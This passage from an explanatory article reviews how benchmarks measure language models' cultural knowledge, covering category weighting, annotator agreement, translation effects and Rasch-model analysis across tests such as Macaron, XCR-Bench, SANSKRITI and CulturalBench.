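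Among the cultural aspects, naming was the easiest, at 92.5%, and objects and units the hardest, at 52.9%. The questions for these two aspects differ in difficulty, so the gap doesn't show that models know more about names than about units. The naming score apparently rests on a single template, which also averages 92.5%. Its question is which country a friend with a given surname probably comes from, so a model only has to link a surname to a country. In the example for objects and units, the model has to say how many of one unit make up a larger one, which is harder.

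Macaron therefore only partly separates subject from reasoning. Its 22 aspects and seven types of reasoning make 154 combinations, which is more than the number of templates. Across 20 countries, that makes 3,080 combinations, but there are only 1,977 scenarios. Separating the two more fully would require several templates for each combination, or fewer aspects. For instance, eight aspects and three types of reasoning make 24 combinations, so 96 templates would provide four for each.

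### How the average can decide the ranking

Suppose a test covers food and dialect. Model A scores 90% on food and 50% on dialect, while model B scores 75% and 70%. Which model is better depends on how much each category counts.

| Weight of food | Weight of dialect | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 58 | 71 |
| 50% | 50% | 70 | 72.5 |
| 80% | 20% | 82 | 74 |

B leads by 2.5 points when the categories have equal weight, but A leads by 8 points when food has 80% of the weight. A overtakes B when food has more than about 57%.

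Any total score weights the categories, even if the test maker never chose weights. If a test has 80 questions about food and 20 about dialect, the percentage of correct answers gives food a weight of 80%. Averaging the two category scores instead gives each a weight of 50%, but each dialect question then counts four times as much as each food question, so an error in a dialect question also affects the total four times as much.

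With 50 questions per category, either lead could also be due to chance. The margin of error on the difference between A and B is about 12 points under either set of weights, if the two models' results are independent. Confirming a lead of 2.5 points would take more than 1,100 questions per category, though fewer may be enough if the models tend to get the same questions wrong.

Rankings on real tests can change in the same way. In *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025) reanalysed a test of image models with 19 tasks in three categories. A model called Rotation ranked sixth when all tasks counted equally, but first when most of the weight went to the category that includes judging the depth or orientation of objects.

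Weights do not always make such a difference. *GENEB* (2026) compares 40 models of genetic sequences on 100 tasks in 13 categories. Weighting all tasks equally produced almost the same ranking as weighting all categories equally (a correlation of 0.988, where 1 means identical). Weights have little effect when the strongest models lead in nearly every category, and more when different models lead in different categories. For example, the rank of a regional model that does well on local dialect but poorly on general knowledge could change a lot.

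Differences in the mix of questions can also distort comparisons between cultures. All nine models with results on LatamQA did better on questions about Spain than on those about Spanish-speaking Latin America, by 2.2 to 10.3 points when the questions were in Spanish. Karmim and colleagues conclude that models know the culture of Spain better. But food makes up a larger share of the articles about Spain, so part of the gap could come from the categories. Calculating both averages with the same category weights would show how much.

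No set of weights is neutral, since even equal weights depend on how finely the list is divided. Splitting "names" into places, people and characters triples its weight relative to each other category. If test makers publish their weights, along with the score and number of questions for each cell, readers with a different purpose can recalculate the total and see whether the leading model stays ahead.

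## Can people and models pick out cultural elements in a text?

A score for food or dialect means little if people disagree about which questions belong in the category. Test makers therefore often ask two or more annotators to label the same items independently. The simplest check is the percentage of items on which they agree, but people who chose labels at random would also agree on some items. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

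κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people sort elements into food, places, festivals and dialect, and both use these labels for 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the elements. If they chose at random in those proportions, both would say "food" 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), "places" 9%, "festivals" 4% and "dialect" 1%, so they would agree 30% of the time by chance. If they agree on 80% of the elements, kappa is (0.8 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.71. With only two labels, each used half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and the same 80% gives a kappa of 0.6. Values between 0.6 and 0.8 are commonly called "substantial" agreement.

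In a study of restaurant menus, people agreed less as the questions became more detailed. For *Cultural Adaptation of Menus*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) collected 4,275 dish names from Chinese restaurants in the UK. Two native Chinese speakers decided whether each name contained a culture-specific item. They disagreed on only 187 names, giving a kappa of 0.91.

Five annotators then graded a sample of 480 names by how figurative they were. "Sweet and sour pork" is concrete, "water-boiled fish" (fish in hot chilli oil) is partly figurative, and "Buddha Jumps Over the Wall" (a dish with abalone and fish maw) is abstract. Kappa for these grades was 0.63, even though Zhang and colleagues had first removed the names on which fewer than three of the five annotators agreed. Kappa was 0.70 for marking which words in a name were culture-specific.

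### Cultural, regional or dialect?

Annotators can also label whole questions by the knowledge they require. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) introduced one widely used set of labels for questions from MMLU, an English multiple-choice test covering 57 school, university and professional subjects. Developers often translate MMLU to test models in other languages. In the study, 200 annotators examined 2,850 MMLU questions, 50 from each subject, and recorded whether a correct answer required cultural, geographic or dialect knowledge. The study labelled questions that required any of these "culturally sensitive" and the rest "culturally agnostic".

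They found that 28% of the questions were culturally sensitive. Of these, 54.7% needed only geographic knowledge, 32.7% only cultural knowledge and 0.5% only knowledge of dialect, and the rest needed a combination. For example, a question about voting in the United States counts as geographic, and one about a "Mom & Pop" business counts as dialect. The culturally sensitive category is broad and would probably include questions of pure geography, such as which ocean Rio de Janeiro lies on.

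Singh and colleagues also ranked 14 models on each group of questions. They report an average shift from the whole-sample ranking of 3.7 positions for the agnostic questions and 7.3 for the sensitive ones. These figures are probably totals for each language, because even a complete reversal of the ranking would move each model by only seven places on average. The larger shift may not be due to culture, since there were only about 800 sensitive questions, which gave chance more effect on the ranking, and hardly any of them were about science or mathematics.

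*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) adapted these labels for questions originally written in Danish, Estonian, Lithuanian, Norwegian and Swedish. Three professional annotators, all native speakers, each gave every one of 100 questions per language a single label: cultural, regional, dialect or none. They were to choose a type of knowledge only if answering the question required it. If several types seemed equally necessary, dialect took precedence over regional, and regional over cultural.

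All three annotators chose the same label for 269 of the 500 questions. Two of the three agreed on another 208, and each chose a different label for the remaining 23. The table shows the majority labels for each language and Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two annotators.

| Language | None | Regional | Cultural | Dialect | No majority | All three agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
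| Danish | 4 | 85 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 63 | 0.20 |
| Estonian | 77 | 19 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 81 | 0.67 |
| Lithuanian | 34 | 41 | 12 | 0 | 13 | 36 | 0.33 |
| Norwegian | 23 | 30 | 41 | 2 | 4 | 37 | 0.37 |
| Swedish | 45 | 2 | 52 | 0 | 1 | 52 | 0.48 |

The annotators found it easier to say whether a question was culturally sensitive at all. All three agreed on that separate yes-or-no label for 403 of the 500 questions.

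The order of precedence did not make the boundary between regional and cultural knowledge clear. Danish annotators mostly chose "regional", and Swedish annotators almost never did. Part of the difference comes from the questions, since the Danish ones were taken from citizenship and residence tests and many of the Swedish ones concerned well-known people and events. But when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled the whole Swedish collection of such facts, it classed 641 questions as regional and 622 as cultural. The Swedish annotators probably had a broader idea of "cultural" than the model did, and an order of precedence is of limited use if people disagree about which categories a question fits.

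The Danish results also show a weakness of kappa. On the yes-or-no label, 277 of the 300 Danish judgements were "sensitive", so chance alone would produce 85.8% agreement. Pairs of annotators agreed 89.3% of the time, which gives a kappa of only 0.25. Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by such lopsided labels, was 0.88. A low kappa can therefore mean that nearly all the items have the same label, and readers also need the raw agreement to interpret it.

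GPT-5.2 matched the human majority on 90.6% of the yes-or-no labels and on 83.9% of the four-way labels that had a majority. Its most common mistake was labeling cultural questions as regional, which it did for 44 of 114. It did worse on a sample of Singh and colleagues' English questions, scoring 73.3% on the yes-or-no label and missing more than a third of the sensitive questions. Thellmann and colleagues attribute this to implicit cues. While developing their instructions, they found that the model overlooked American units of measurement and idioms such as "blue-collar". A model that treats American references as neutral will underestimate how much of a test depends on American culture.

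### Can a translated test replace a local one?

Thellmann and colleagues needed the labels for a larger study of whether machine-translated MMLU questions give the same results as tests written in the local language. They ran 29 open-weight models on seven pairings of a translated test with a local one.

The rankings from the translated and local tests were closest for a set of Swedish university entrance and professional licensing exams. Roughly 19 out of 20 pairs of models were in the same order in both rankings, and the same five models came top. For a set of questions about Swedish people and events, only about three out of four pairs were in the same order.

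Since strong models tend to do well on every test, similar rankings could reflect general ability. The researchers checked whether the translated score helped predict the local score after accounting for a model's size and its reading comprehension in the language. It clearly did for four of the seven local tests. The evidence was weaker for two others, and there was no significant effect for the test of Swedish facts.

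The number of cultural questions did not determine the outcome. A Norwegian broadcaster's quiz was among the four clear cases, although GPT-5.2 labelled 86% of its questions as culturally sensitive. Thellmann and colleagues conclude that a translated test is a reasonable substitute if the original covers similar knowledge, while local facts may require a local test. The test of Swedish facts is weaker evidence for needing a local test than it seems, because it was also the only test with free answers. Even so, translating the American test cannot add Swedish content that the original lacks.

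### Finding the element inside a sentence

Labels for whole questions do not show whether a model can find the cultural element itself. One approach is to look for signs that a word is culture-specific. Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that flags words in a dish name if they pass at least two of three checks:

- The word disappears when one translation system puts the name into English and another puts it back into Chinese.
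- The word is rare.
- Its Wikipedia page has a section on history.

None of these is reliable alone. A word can get lost in translation because it is difficult rather than cultural. In most categories, combining them worked better than asking a GPT model, at least with the models available in 2024.

*XCR-Bench* (Kabir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested models on complete sentences. Its 1,098 culture-specific items, mainly American and British, came from two databases of cultural knowledge. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote a sentence for every item, and two people chose the best of the three.

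Two annotators then assigned each item to a category, starting from Newmark's list. They read each item's sentence first, because context can change the category. Jeans, for example, are material culture if someone wears them with a white T-shirt, but social culture if the sentence says that an office allows them on Fridays. The annotators' agreement (kappa) was 0.68 for the categories and 0.64 for a second label, which records how visible the element is to outsiders.

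The final version has seven narrower categories, all under two of Newmark's five headings, "social culture" and "organisations, customs and ideas". Material culture, ecology and gestures have no categories of their own, so the results show little about food or place names.

In the first task, **identification**, the model sees a sentence and has to name the terms that are specific to American or British culture. In the second, **prediction**, the cultural term is missing and the model has to fill the gap. The table gives the percentage scores for both tasks. "Exact" scores count only answers that match the expected words, and "partial" scores give credit for similar ones.

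| Model | Identification, exact | Identification, partial | Prediction, exact | Prediction, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 60.0 | 47.3 | 81.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.0 | 60.5 | 46.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-Max | 55.0 | 59.8 | 43.7 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o | 50.9 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 78.5 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 48.7 | 57.2 | 42.9 | 79.0 |
| Llama-3.3 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 44.9 | 57.7 | 31.9 | 68.3 |
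| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 51.3 | 55.1 | 30.0 | 69.5 |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so they are several generations behind the models of late 2026. Three of them also wrote the test sentences, which may have helped them, particularly when filling gaps in their own writing.

Kabir and colleagues conclude that prediction is much easier for models than identification, but their scores don't show which task is harder. The conclusion depends on partial scores, which are calculated differently for the two tasks. For identification, partial credit depends on spelling, and extra terms lower the score. For prediction, it depends on similarity of meaning, so a loosely related phrase can get substantial credit. On exact matches, all eight models did better at identification, but that comparison isn't fair either, since several different words may fit a gap.

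Another flaw in the exact score for identification is that it does not penalise a model for naming too many terms. Llama-3.3 scored lower on partial matches than on exact ones, which suggests that it often listed terms that were not in the answer key.

Kabir and colleagues also argue that identification requires explicit reasoning. They compare DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, with DeepSeek-V3.2 in a mode without reasoning. V3.2 scored lower on exact matches, at 52.3%, but its partial score of 59.9% was almost the same as R1's. This is weak support for the claim because the two models also differ in other ways.

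The next table shows the average partial scores of the eight models by category.

| Category | Example | Approximate number of items | Identification | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural stereotype | Helicopter parents | 65 | 75 | 75 |
| Sports tradition | Little League games | 25 | 64 | 61 |
| Workplace culture | Business cards | 130 | 63 | 70 |
| Social tradition | Hogmanay | 360 | 60 | 80 |
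| Cultural reference | Fahrenheit | 170 | 56 | 80 |
| Cultural value | Wild horses as a symbol of America | 25 | 55 | 80 |
| Social etiquette | Thanking a stranger | 250 | 43 | 72 |

Social etiquette was the hardest category for every model to identify, and it has enough items for the result to be more than chance. Part of the difficulty comes from the answer key. In one sentence, a man thanks a stranger for holding a lift door, and the expected answer is "thanked". Many people would probably choose holding the door, or nothing at all. "Thanked" is also an ordinary verb, while a phrase like "helicopter parents" stands out in any sentence, so models may be noticing distinctive wording more than culture. The kappa of 0.68 doesn't measure how well people would do at this task, because the annotators were categorising items that someone had already marked.

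Sports had the lowest prediction score, but it was based on only about 25 items. The sentences also allow other answers. For example, if a family attends something every Saturday in the baseball season, "Little League games" is only one possibility.

### Replacing an element with a local one

In the third task in *XCR-Bench*, **adaptation**, the model has to replace a marked item with something suitable for an Arab, Chinese or Bengali setting, once in English and once in the local language. Native speakers wrote the reference answers, with separate versions for Bangladesh and the Indian state of West Bengal. For a sentence about decorating the house for Halloween, they chose the Lantern Festival for the Chinese version, Eid or Ramadan for the Arabic one, Durga Puja for West Bengal and Eid-ul-Fitr for Bangladesh. They could mark an item as impossible to transfer if it would offend local norms,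 as the guidelines suggest for a dating app in some Arab settings.

Kabir and colleagues did not calculate a kappa for these answers, because two different replacements can both be right. For example, a Bengali family's "long drive" could become rickshaw rides and street food, or stay as it is. But the scoring measures how close the model's replacement is in meaning to the one reference answer that the annotators settled on, so a good alternative can lose marks.

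On average, the replacements scored between 29 and 35 out of 100 in English. In the local languages, they scored 72 for Chinese, 66 for Arabic and about 44 for Bengali. But each language has its own scoring model, so the scores can't be used to conclude that models adapt better in Chinese than in English or Bengali.

The two Bengali versions use the same scoring model, so they can be compared more safely. The average score was higher on the West Bengal version, by 2.1 points in English and 1.5 in Bengali. Models often chose Puja, a Hindu festival, where Bangladeshi annotators preferred Eid, and *dada* for "brother" where the annotators preferred *bhai*. About 59% of Bengali speakers live in Bangladesh and 38% in West Bengal, so the models favoured the smaller group. The difference is small, and the researchers' tests could detect an advantage only for West Bengal, not for Bangladesh. Even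 so, a single category score for "Bengali culture" would hide this difference.

### Which categories go wrong in translation?

*From Words to Worlds* describes *CulT-Eval*, an evaluation set of 7,959 Chinese sentences with English reference translations. GPT-5 searched literature, subtitles, news and official documents for sentences with cultural expressions. Trained annotators then checked its suggestions, marked the expression in both languages and explained it in one sentence.

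Each expression has one primary label, based on its main function in the sentence, even if it also fits another category. Linguistic culture, which includes idioms and slang, accounts for 31.6% of the expressions, social culture for 30.1%, material culture for 20.0%, ecological culture for 10.5% and religious culture for 7.8%. No kappa is reported for these labels, so it is unclear how consistently people would assign them.

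The set is most useful for showing how translations fail. Its seven types of error include omitting the expression, translating it word for word, replacing it with something bland, choosing a misleading local equivalent, and adding explanations that go beyond the source. Standard automatic scores detect omissions but miss most of the other errors, because a literal translation can share many words with the reference translation and still lose the meaning. BLEU, a common measure of overlapping wording, had a correlation of only 0.30 with human judgements of whether the cultural expression was right. COMET, which is trained on human ratings of translations, had a correlation of 0.45.

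A language model that marked the translations using the written explanations did better, with a correlation of 0.68. In a separate check on translations from one model, removing the explanations reduced the correlation from 0.88 to 0.62, so a marking model cannot be relied on to supply the cultural knowledge itself.

*CulT-Eval* analyses errors by type of failure and does not compare the categories. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares them using sentences from novels such as *The Great Gatsby*, *Anna Karenina* and *Don Quixote*, in 12 translation directions between English, Chinese, Japanese, Spanish and Russian. Two language models picked out the culture-specific items, a third filtered the list, and people removed sentences with poor reference translations. GPT-5-nano scored the results from 1 to 7.

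| Category | Accuracy in context | Cultural adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Geographic and ecological | 5.03 | 5.30 |
| Organisations and institutions | 4.88 | 5.05 |
| Material culture | 4.64 | 4.85 |
| Social culture and customs | 4.58 | 4.83 |
| Language symbols | 4.39 | 4.73 |

Language symbols, whose meaning does not follow from the individual words, were the hardest category. Customs were the second hardest, which fits the poor results for etiquette in *XCR-Bench*. Places, plants and animals were the easiest, probably because many of them have an established name in the other language.

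The differences are modest, at most 0.64 points on the seven-point scale, and the scores are rough. GPT-5-nano agreed only moderately with human translators, about as well as two translators agreed with each other. The novels are classics with several published translations, and the models have probably seen some of these, so the scores may be higher than for a new book, especially for famous passages.

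Of the systems tested, xAI's Grok-4.1 had the highest average across the test's five aspects of quality, at 5.18. GPT-4 followed with 5.14, and Google Translate scored 4.50. Without special instructions, most models stayed close to the literal meaning of the source. When Yuan and colleagues asked for translations that would read naturally to the new audience, GPT-4o's naturalness score rose from 4.61 to 4.94, while its fidelity score fell from 5.10 to 4.94. How a model translates a cultural element thus depends partly on the kind of translation the user requests.

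The researchers also gave seven models multiple-choice questions about the correct translation of each item. When a model answered all the questions for certain sentences correctly, its translations of those sentences scored 0.5 to 0.8 points higher for accuracy in context than its translations of other sentences. But some translations were poor even when the model had chosen the right wording from a list.

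## Do models know some categories better than others?

Models usually score higher on some categories than on others, but the order changes from study to study. Food is among the weakest subjects in a large test on India but the strongest in a Bengali test that uses pictures. The gaps can be wide. In the Bengali test, one model's scores ranged from 30% to 74%, depending on the category.

All the category scores below come from models released in 2025 or earlier, several generations behind those of late 2026. The scores are out of date as a measure of what current models know, but the problems of comparing categories apply just as much to newer models.

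### Which categories come out strongest and weakest?

Maji and colleagues tested 11 models on SANSKRITI, their set of multiple-choice questions about India. Forty annotators wrote the questions from Wikipedia, a newspaper and websites about travel, art and customs. GPT-4o had the highest average score (87%), just ahead of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B (86%). Of the 16 subjects, models did notably well on religion, medicine and "cultural common sense" (shared knowledge and social norms). They generally struggled with costume, cuisine and art. The result for medicine is less certain because that subject has among the fewest questions.

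*From Facts to Folklore* (Chowdhury, Haque and colleagues, 2025) presents BLanCK, a dataset on Bengali culture that includes folk traditions, cooking and regional dialects. Models either answer a question or fill in a missing word. They did better on sports, health and organisations than on events, entertainment and people. Chowdhury and colleagues count the first group as non-cultural and conclude that models know Bengali culture less well than other subjects. That conclusion depends on how they classify the topics. On the twelve-category list, many organisations would be local institutions and sport would be entertainment, so the same scores would show models doing better on some cultural categories than on others.

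*Many Dialects, Many Languages, One Cultural Lens* (2026) is the Bengali test with pictures. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, answered 74% of its questions about food correctly, 66% about nature, 61% about well-known people, 44% about sports, 39% about politics and 31% about national achievements. Sports were fairly weak here but strong in BLanCK, which also covers Bengali culture. The order changed when the prompt included a few worked examples. The model's score for food fell to 63%, and nature came top at 74%.

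The table shows how well models did on five groups of categories in each study. A dash means that the study has no such category or does not single it out as strong or weak.

| Category | Maji and colleagues: India, text | Chowdhury and colleagues: Bengali, text | *Many Dialects, Many Languages, One Cultural Lens*: Bengali, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and places | – | Weak (people) | Middling (people) |
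| Food | Weak | – | Strong |
| Celebrations | – | Weak, if "events" includes festivals | – |
| Institutions | – | Strong (organisations) | Weak, if "politics" includes them |
| Dialect | – | – | – |

No row shows the same result twice, and dialect doesn't stand out in any of the three tests. Among other tests, naming was easiest in Macaron and etiquette was hardest to identify in XCR-Bench.

Part of the disagreement arises because the "food" questions in these tests cover two different kinds of knowledge. A photograph of a dish shows its shape and some of its ingredients, which helps a model that has never encountered the dish's name. A typical SANSKRITI question asks which Indian state is known for something, and a model can know a dish well without knowing which state is known for it.

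### Larger tests that do not rank their topics

Three other projects cover many more countries and divide their material by topic, but they do not report which topics models know best.

*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,696 questions in English about 45 countries and regions. Annotators had no fixed categories to follow. They thought of situations from their own lives, such as Singaporeans reserving a seat with a packet of tissues, and a language model turned each one into a multiple-choice question. Another model tried to answer the question, and the annotators could then revise it to make it harder for that model. Five local people checked each question, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed on an answer.

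GPT-4o then sorted the finished questions into 17 topics. Nine topics cover daily life, including food, clothing and work, and four cover etiquette, such as greetings and gifts. The other four are celebrations, politics, religion and a miscellaneous group. Since people wrote about whatever came to mind, the mix varies by country. For example, 38.9% of the Italian questions are about food, and 23.8% of the Israeli ones are about religion.

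On the harder of the two versions of Chiu and colleagues' test, models averaged 57.9% on questions about North America and 37.8% on questions about the Middle East. Some of that gap could come from differences in the mix of topics between the two regions' questions.

*CulturALL* has 2,610 test items in 14 languages, covering 51 countries and regions. Its 16 topics include food, belief, heritage, language, education, government, finance and pets. Each item describes a practical situation. In one, the model must work out which Chinese festival falls in late August and which flowers would suit it. The items come from annotators' experience, six existing evaluation sets and posts on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network.

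Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 44.5% with web search and 37.9% without it. Without search, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 37.6% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 36.7%. The results are broken down by language and difficulty, but not by topic.

CulturalBench and CulturALL both label their questions by topic, so anyone with a model's answers could calculate the missing topic scores. If the topics were equal in size, each would have about 100 questions in CulturalBench and 160 in CulturALL. The margins of error would be roughly 10 and 8 percentage points, so the scores could show large differences between topics but not small ones.

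Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MAKIEVAL*, do without questions and answers. They ask a model to write about 50 words on, for example, a person from Turkey having dinner. A second model picks out the foods mentioned, and a program looks them up in Wikidata. The prompts cover food, beverages, clothing, books, music and transport, in 13 languages and for 19 countries and regions. Each of the seven models wrote 500 texts per prompt, which Zhao and colleagues scored in four ways:

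- **granularity:** how many of the mentions are specific ("spaghetti") and how many general ("pasta dishes")
- **diversity:** how many different things the texts mention
- **culture specificity:** what share of them belong to the country in the prompt
- **consensus:** how far the things mentioned in one language match those mentioned in another

These measures record what a model mentions, which can be much less than it knows. In one case, 499 of 500 English texts about books in the United States named *To Kill a Mockingbird*, though the model's training data surely included other American books. The measures are also hard to compare between topics. There are far more songs than means of transport, so a higher diversity score for music would not show that a model knows music better.

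### Are the questions in some categories harder?

A low score for food can mean that a model knows little about food, or that the test asks difficult questions about it. SANSKRITI shows how easily the two become mixed. It has four types of question, on which GPT-4o scored as follows:

| Type of question | GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | 96% |
| Which country? | 93% |
| What is this associated with? | 82% |
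| Which Indian state? | 80% |

In the examples that Maji and colleagues print, the answer to every country question is India, which is easy to guess in a test about India. The state questions list four states as options, and these may share dishes and styles of dress.

Suppose 70% of the questions on religion were general knowledge and 30% required naming a state, and the proportions were reversed for cuisine. GPT-4o would score about 91% on religion and 85% on cuisine, even if its accuracy on each type of question were the same for both subjects. An appendix to the paper charts the subjects separately for each type of question, which is a fairer comparison.

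The question format also affects scores. Chiu and colleagues made a harder version of their test by splitting each multiple-choice question into four true-or-false statements. A model gets credit only if it judges all four correctly, so guessing succeeds 6.25% of the time. OpenAI's o1 fell from 89.6% to 61.4%, while people scored 92.4%. Much of o1's drop may come from the scoring rule, because a model that judged 88.5% of single statements correctly would get all four right about 61% of the time if its errors were independent.

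Multiple-choice questions can also favour some categories. Chiu and colleagues had a program ignore the question and choose the option closest in meaning to the country's name. It chose correctly 40.4% of the time. This method would probably work better for a question about utensils in China that has "chopsticks" as an option than for one about when to arrive at a party in Peru, whose options are lengths of time. If so, models would appear to know food better than punctuality.

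Selecting questions for difficulty creates the opposite problem, because it can hide real differences between categories. Three models answered each draft item for *CulturALL*, and an item passed if at most one answer was correct. Annotators tried to make the items that failed harder, for example by replacing "Hong Kong" with the name of a hiking trail there.

A stricter version of this rule would discard the easy items. If each of the three models knew 90% of the answers about food and 60% of those about dialect, and their errors were independent, only 2.8% of the food questions would remain, compared with 35.2% of the dialect questions. The models would score 32% on the remaining food questions and 27% on the remaining dialect questions, so the gap would shrink from 30 points to five. The real procedure is milder because annotators rewrote the easy items and could leave them unchanged.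 But the food and dialect scores on a test built this way would still be a poor measure of how well models know the two subjects in general.

Comparing models with local people is the most direct way to tell whether a model scores low on a category because the questions are hard or because it lacks the knowledge. Chiu and colleagues made this comparison for questions with more than one correct answer, such as which utensils Chinese people usually use (chopsticks, but also spoons). People scored 6.1 points lower on these than on questions with a single answer, while o1 scored 45.5 points lower. The questions are thus a little harder for everyone and much harder for the model, which tends to settle on one answer. The set has only 142 such questions, and the rule that four of five people must agree keeps human scores high on all questions. Even so, the same comparison for food, names and celebrations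 would be more informative than the models' scores alone.

### Does the language of the question explain the gaps?

A model may contain a fact but still answer a question about it incorrectly because it processes the question's language poorly. Testing the same questions in two languages should reveal this, but the results conflict.

| Test | Model | English | Local language |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench, questions on China, Taiwan and Hong Kong | GPT-4o | 90.6% | 87.9% |
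| CulturalBench, same questions | Qwen 2.5 72B | 85.9% | 79.9% |
| *CulturALL*, all languages | Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 36.4% | 44.5% |

In each case, the model did better in the language of the original test. The CulturalBench questions were in English, and volunteers translated them into Chinese. The *CulturALL* items were in local languages, and GPT-4o translated them into English. Models also did better in English on Macaron, which was written in English. Translation can introduce errors or lose wording that a model would recognise.

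Translating a question can also remove a clue about which country it concerns. The items in *CulturALL* deliberately leave out explicit hints about the country, so a question in Chinese suggests China, but its English translation may not. Zhao and colleagues found that language can be a strong clue. When their prompts named no country, Llama 3 often mentioned Chinese things when prompted in Chinese and Turkish things when prompted in Turkish.

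The language of the prompt also affects which facts a model mentions about a country. For the three models with the highest consensus, only about 20% of the things mentioned in either of two languages were mentioned in both. On average, models mentioned a slightly wider range of things when the prompt was in the country's own language (26.5 against 23.6). But naming the country in an English prompt usually did the most to make the answer specific to that country.

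If translation is the problem, it should affect some categories more than others. A question about what "arvo" means is harder to translate than one about the date of Thanksgiving, because it depends on the wording. A translated test could therefore make a model look worse at dialect than at celebrations even if it knows both equally well.

### Separating language skill from cultural knowledge

*The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt to separate the two. It tested about 80 models in 13 languages. The models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are newer than any of the models above.

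They used a Rasch model, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of those who answer them at the same time. The probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference between ability (θ) and difficulty (b):

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

If ability equals difficulty, the probability of a right answer is 50%. It rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher and falls to 27% if ability is one unit lower. A program starts with rough values for every ability and difficulty, then adjusts them until the predicted probabilities fit the right and wrong answers as closely as possible.

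Zhang and colleagues gave each question a single difficulty, whatever language it was in. Each AI model received four abilities for each local language: one for questions about the culture and one for questions that need no cultural knowledge, both in English and in the local language. From these they calculated three differences:

- **GlobalGap:** ability in the local language minus ability in English, on questions that need no cultural knowledge
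- **LocalGap:** the same difference on questions about the culture
- **KnowledgeGap:** LocalGap minus GlobalGap

The GlobalGap measures a model's general skill in the language. Subtracting it should leave any extra benefit of asking about a culture in its own language. The next table gives the averages for groups of languages, ordered from those with the least digital material to those with the most.

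| Languages | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

If a model has a 50% chance of answering a general question correctly in English, a GlobalGap of −1.22 lowers that chance to about 23% in Telugu or Nepali. For a question about the local culture, the LocalGap of −0.27 lowers it from 50% to only about 43%. The model still does better in English, but by much less than we would expect from its weak command of Telugu or Nepali.

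The KnowledgeGap was positive for 98% of model-language pairs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that local languages often give better access to cultural knowledge, and that poor language skill hides this advantage in ordinary scores. The advantage is directly visible in the newest commercial models, which have the smallest language problem and answered most of the cultural questions better in the local language than in English.

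Another possible explanation for the KnowledgeGap is that models do better with a question's original wording, perhaps because that exact question was in their training data. The general questions were originally written in English and come from the translated versions of MMLU that Singh and colleagues assembled. The cultural questions come mostly from local exams, and Claude Sonnet 4 translated them into English. An advantage for original wording would therefore lower the GlobalGap and raise the LocalGap, both of which make the KnowledgeGap larger. Native speakers checked the translations of the cultural questions for errors, but this would not remove an advantage that comes from familiarity with the originals.

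Zhang and colleagues do not compare how well models know different cultural categories, and their method could not rank the categories without more information. If every food question were one unit harder and every model were one unit better at food, the predicted answers would be the same, so more data from the models would not help distinguish the two cases. The comparison between languages avoids this problem because the same questions appear in both.

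A Rasch model could still show that one AI model knows more about food than another, since both answer the same questions. To find out whether models in general know less about food than about religion, researchers would need an outside reference point. Answers from local people would provide one if those people know both subjects equally well.

### Do models know best what people write about most?

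Models should do better on subjects that appear often in their training text. The most direct support comes from BLanCK, where scores rose with the popularity of the topic, according to *From Facts to Folklore*. Scores also rose substantially when the models were given relevant text with the question, even for well-known terms. This suggests that the models could read the Bengali but often lacked the fact or failed to recall it. Popularity may not fully explain the higher scores on popular topics, because people may also ask easier questions about famous things.

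Results by place fit the same explanation. In SANSKRITI, models did relatively well on Delhi and Maharashtra, which includes Mumbai, and poorly on the north-eastern states of Sikkim, Tripura and Arunachal Pradesh. Maji and colleagues note that models tended to do better on states with globally known cities. Chiu and colleagues suggest that the strong results for North America reflect its share of the web, and that those for South Asia may also reflect the many Indian workers who help to train models.

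Where a model's developer is based seems to matter less, at least on tests in English. On the harder CulturalBench questions about East Asia, the Chinese model Qwen 2.5 scored 58.8% and GPT-4o scored 64.6%. On Western Europe, the French model Mistral Large scored 44.6% and GPT-4o scored 56.2%. Zhang and colleagues found that Chinese models gained more than others from answering cultural questions in Chinese, and French models gained more from answering in French, so a test only in English may miss some of what these models learned from Chinese or French text.

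Frequency explains differences between categories less well. The web is full of writing about food, yet cuisine was one of the subjects models scored lowest on in SANSKRITI. This is probably because a fact can be rare even when its subject is common. Thousands of pages may give a recipe for a dish without mentioning the Indian state it comes from. It would therefore be more useful to count how often the particular fact appears, since a total for the whole category could mislead.

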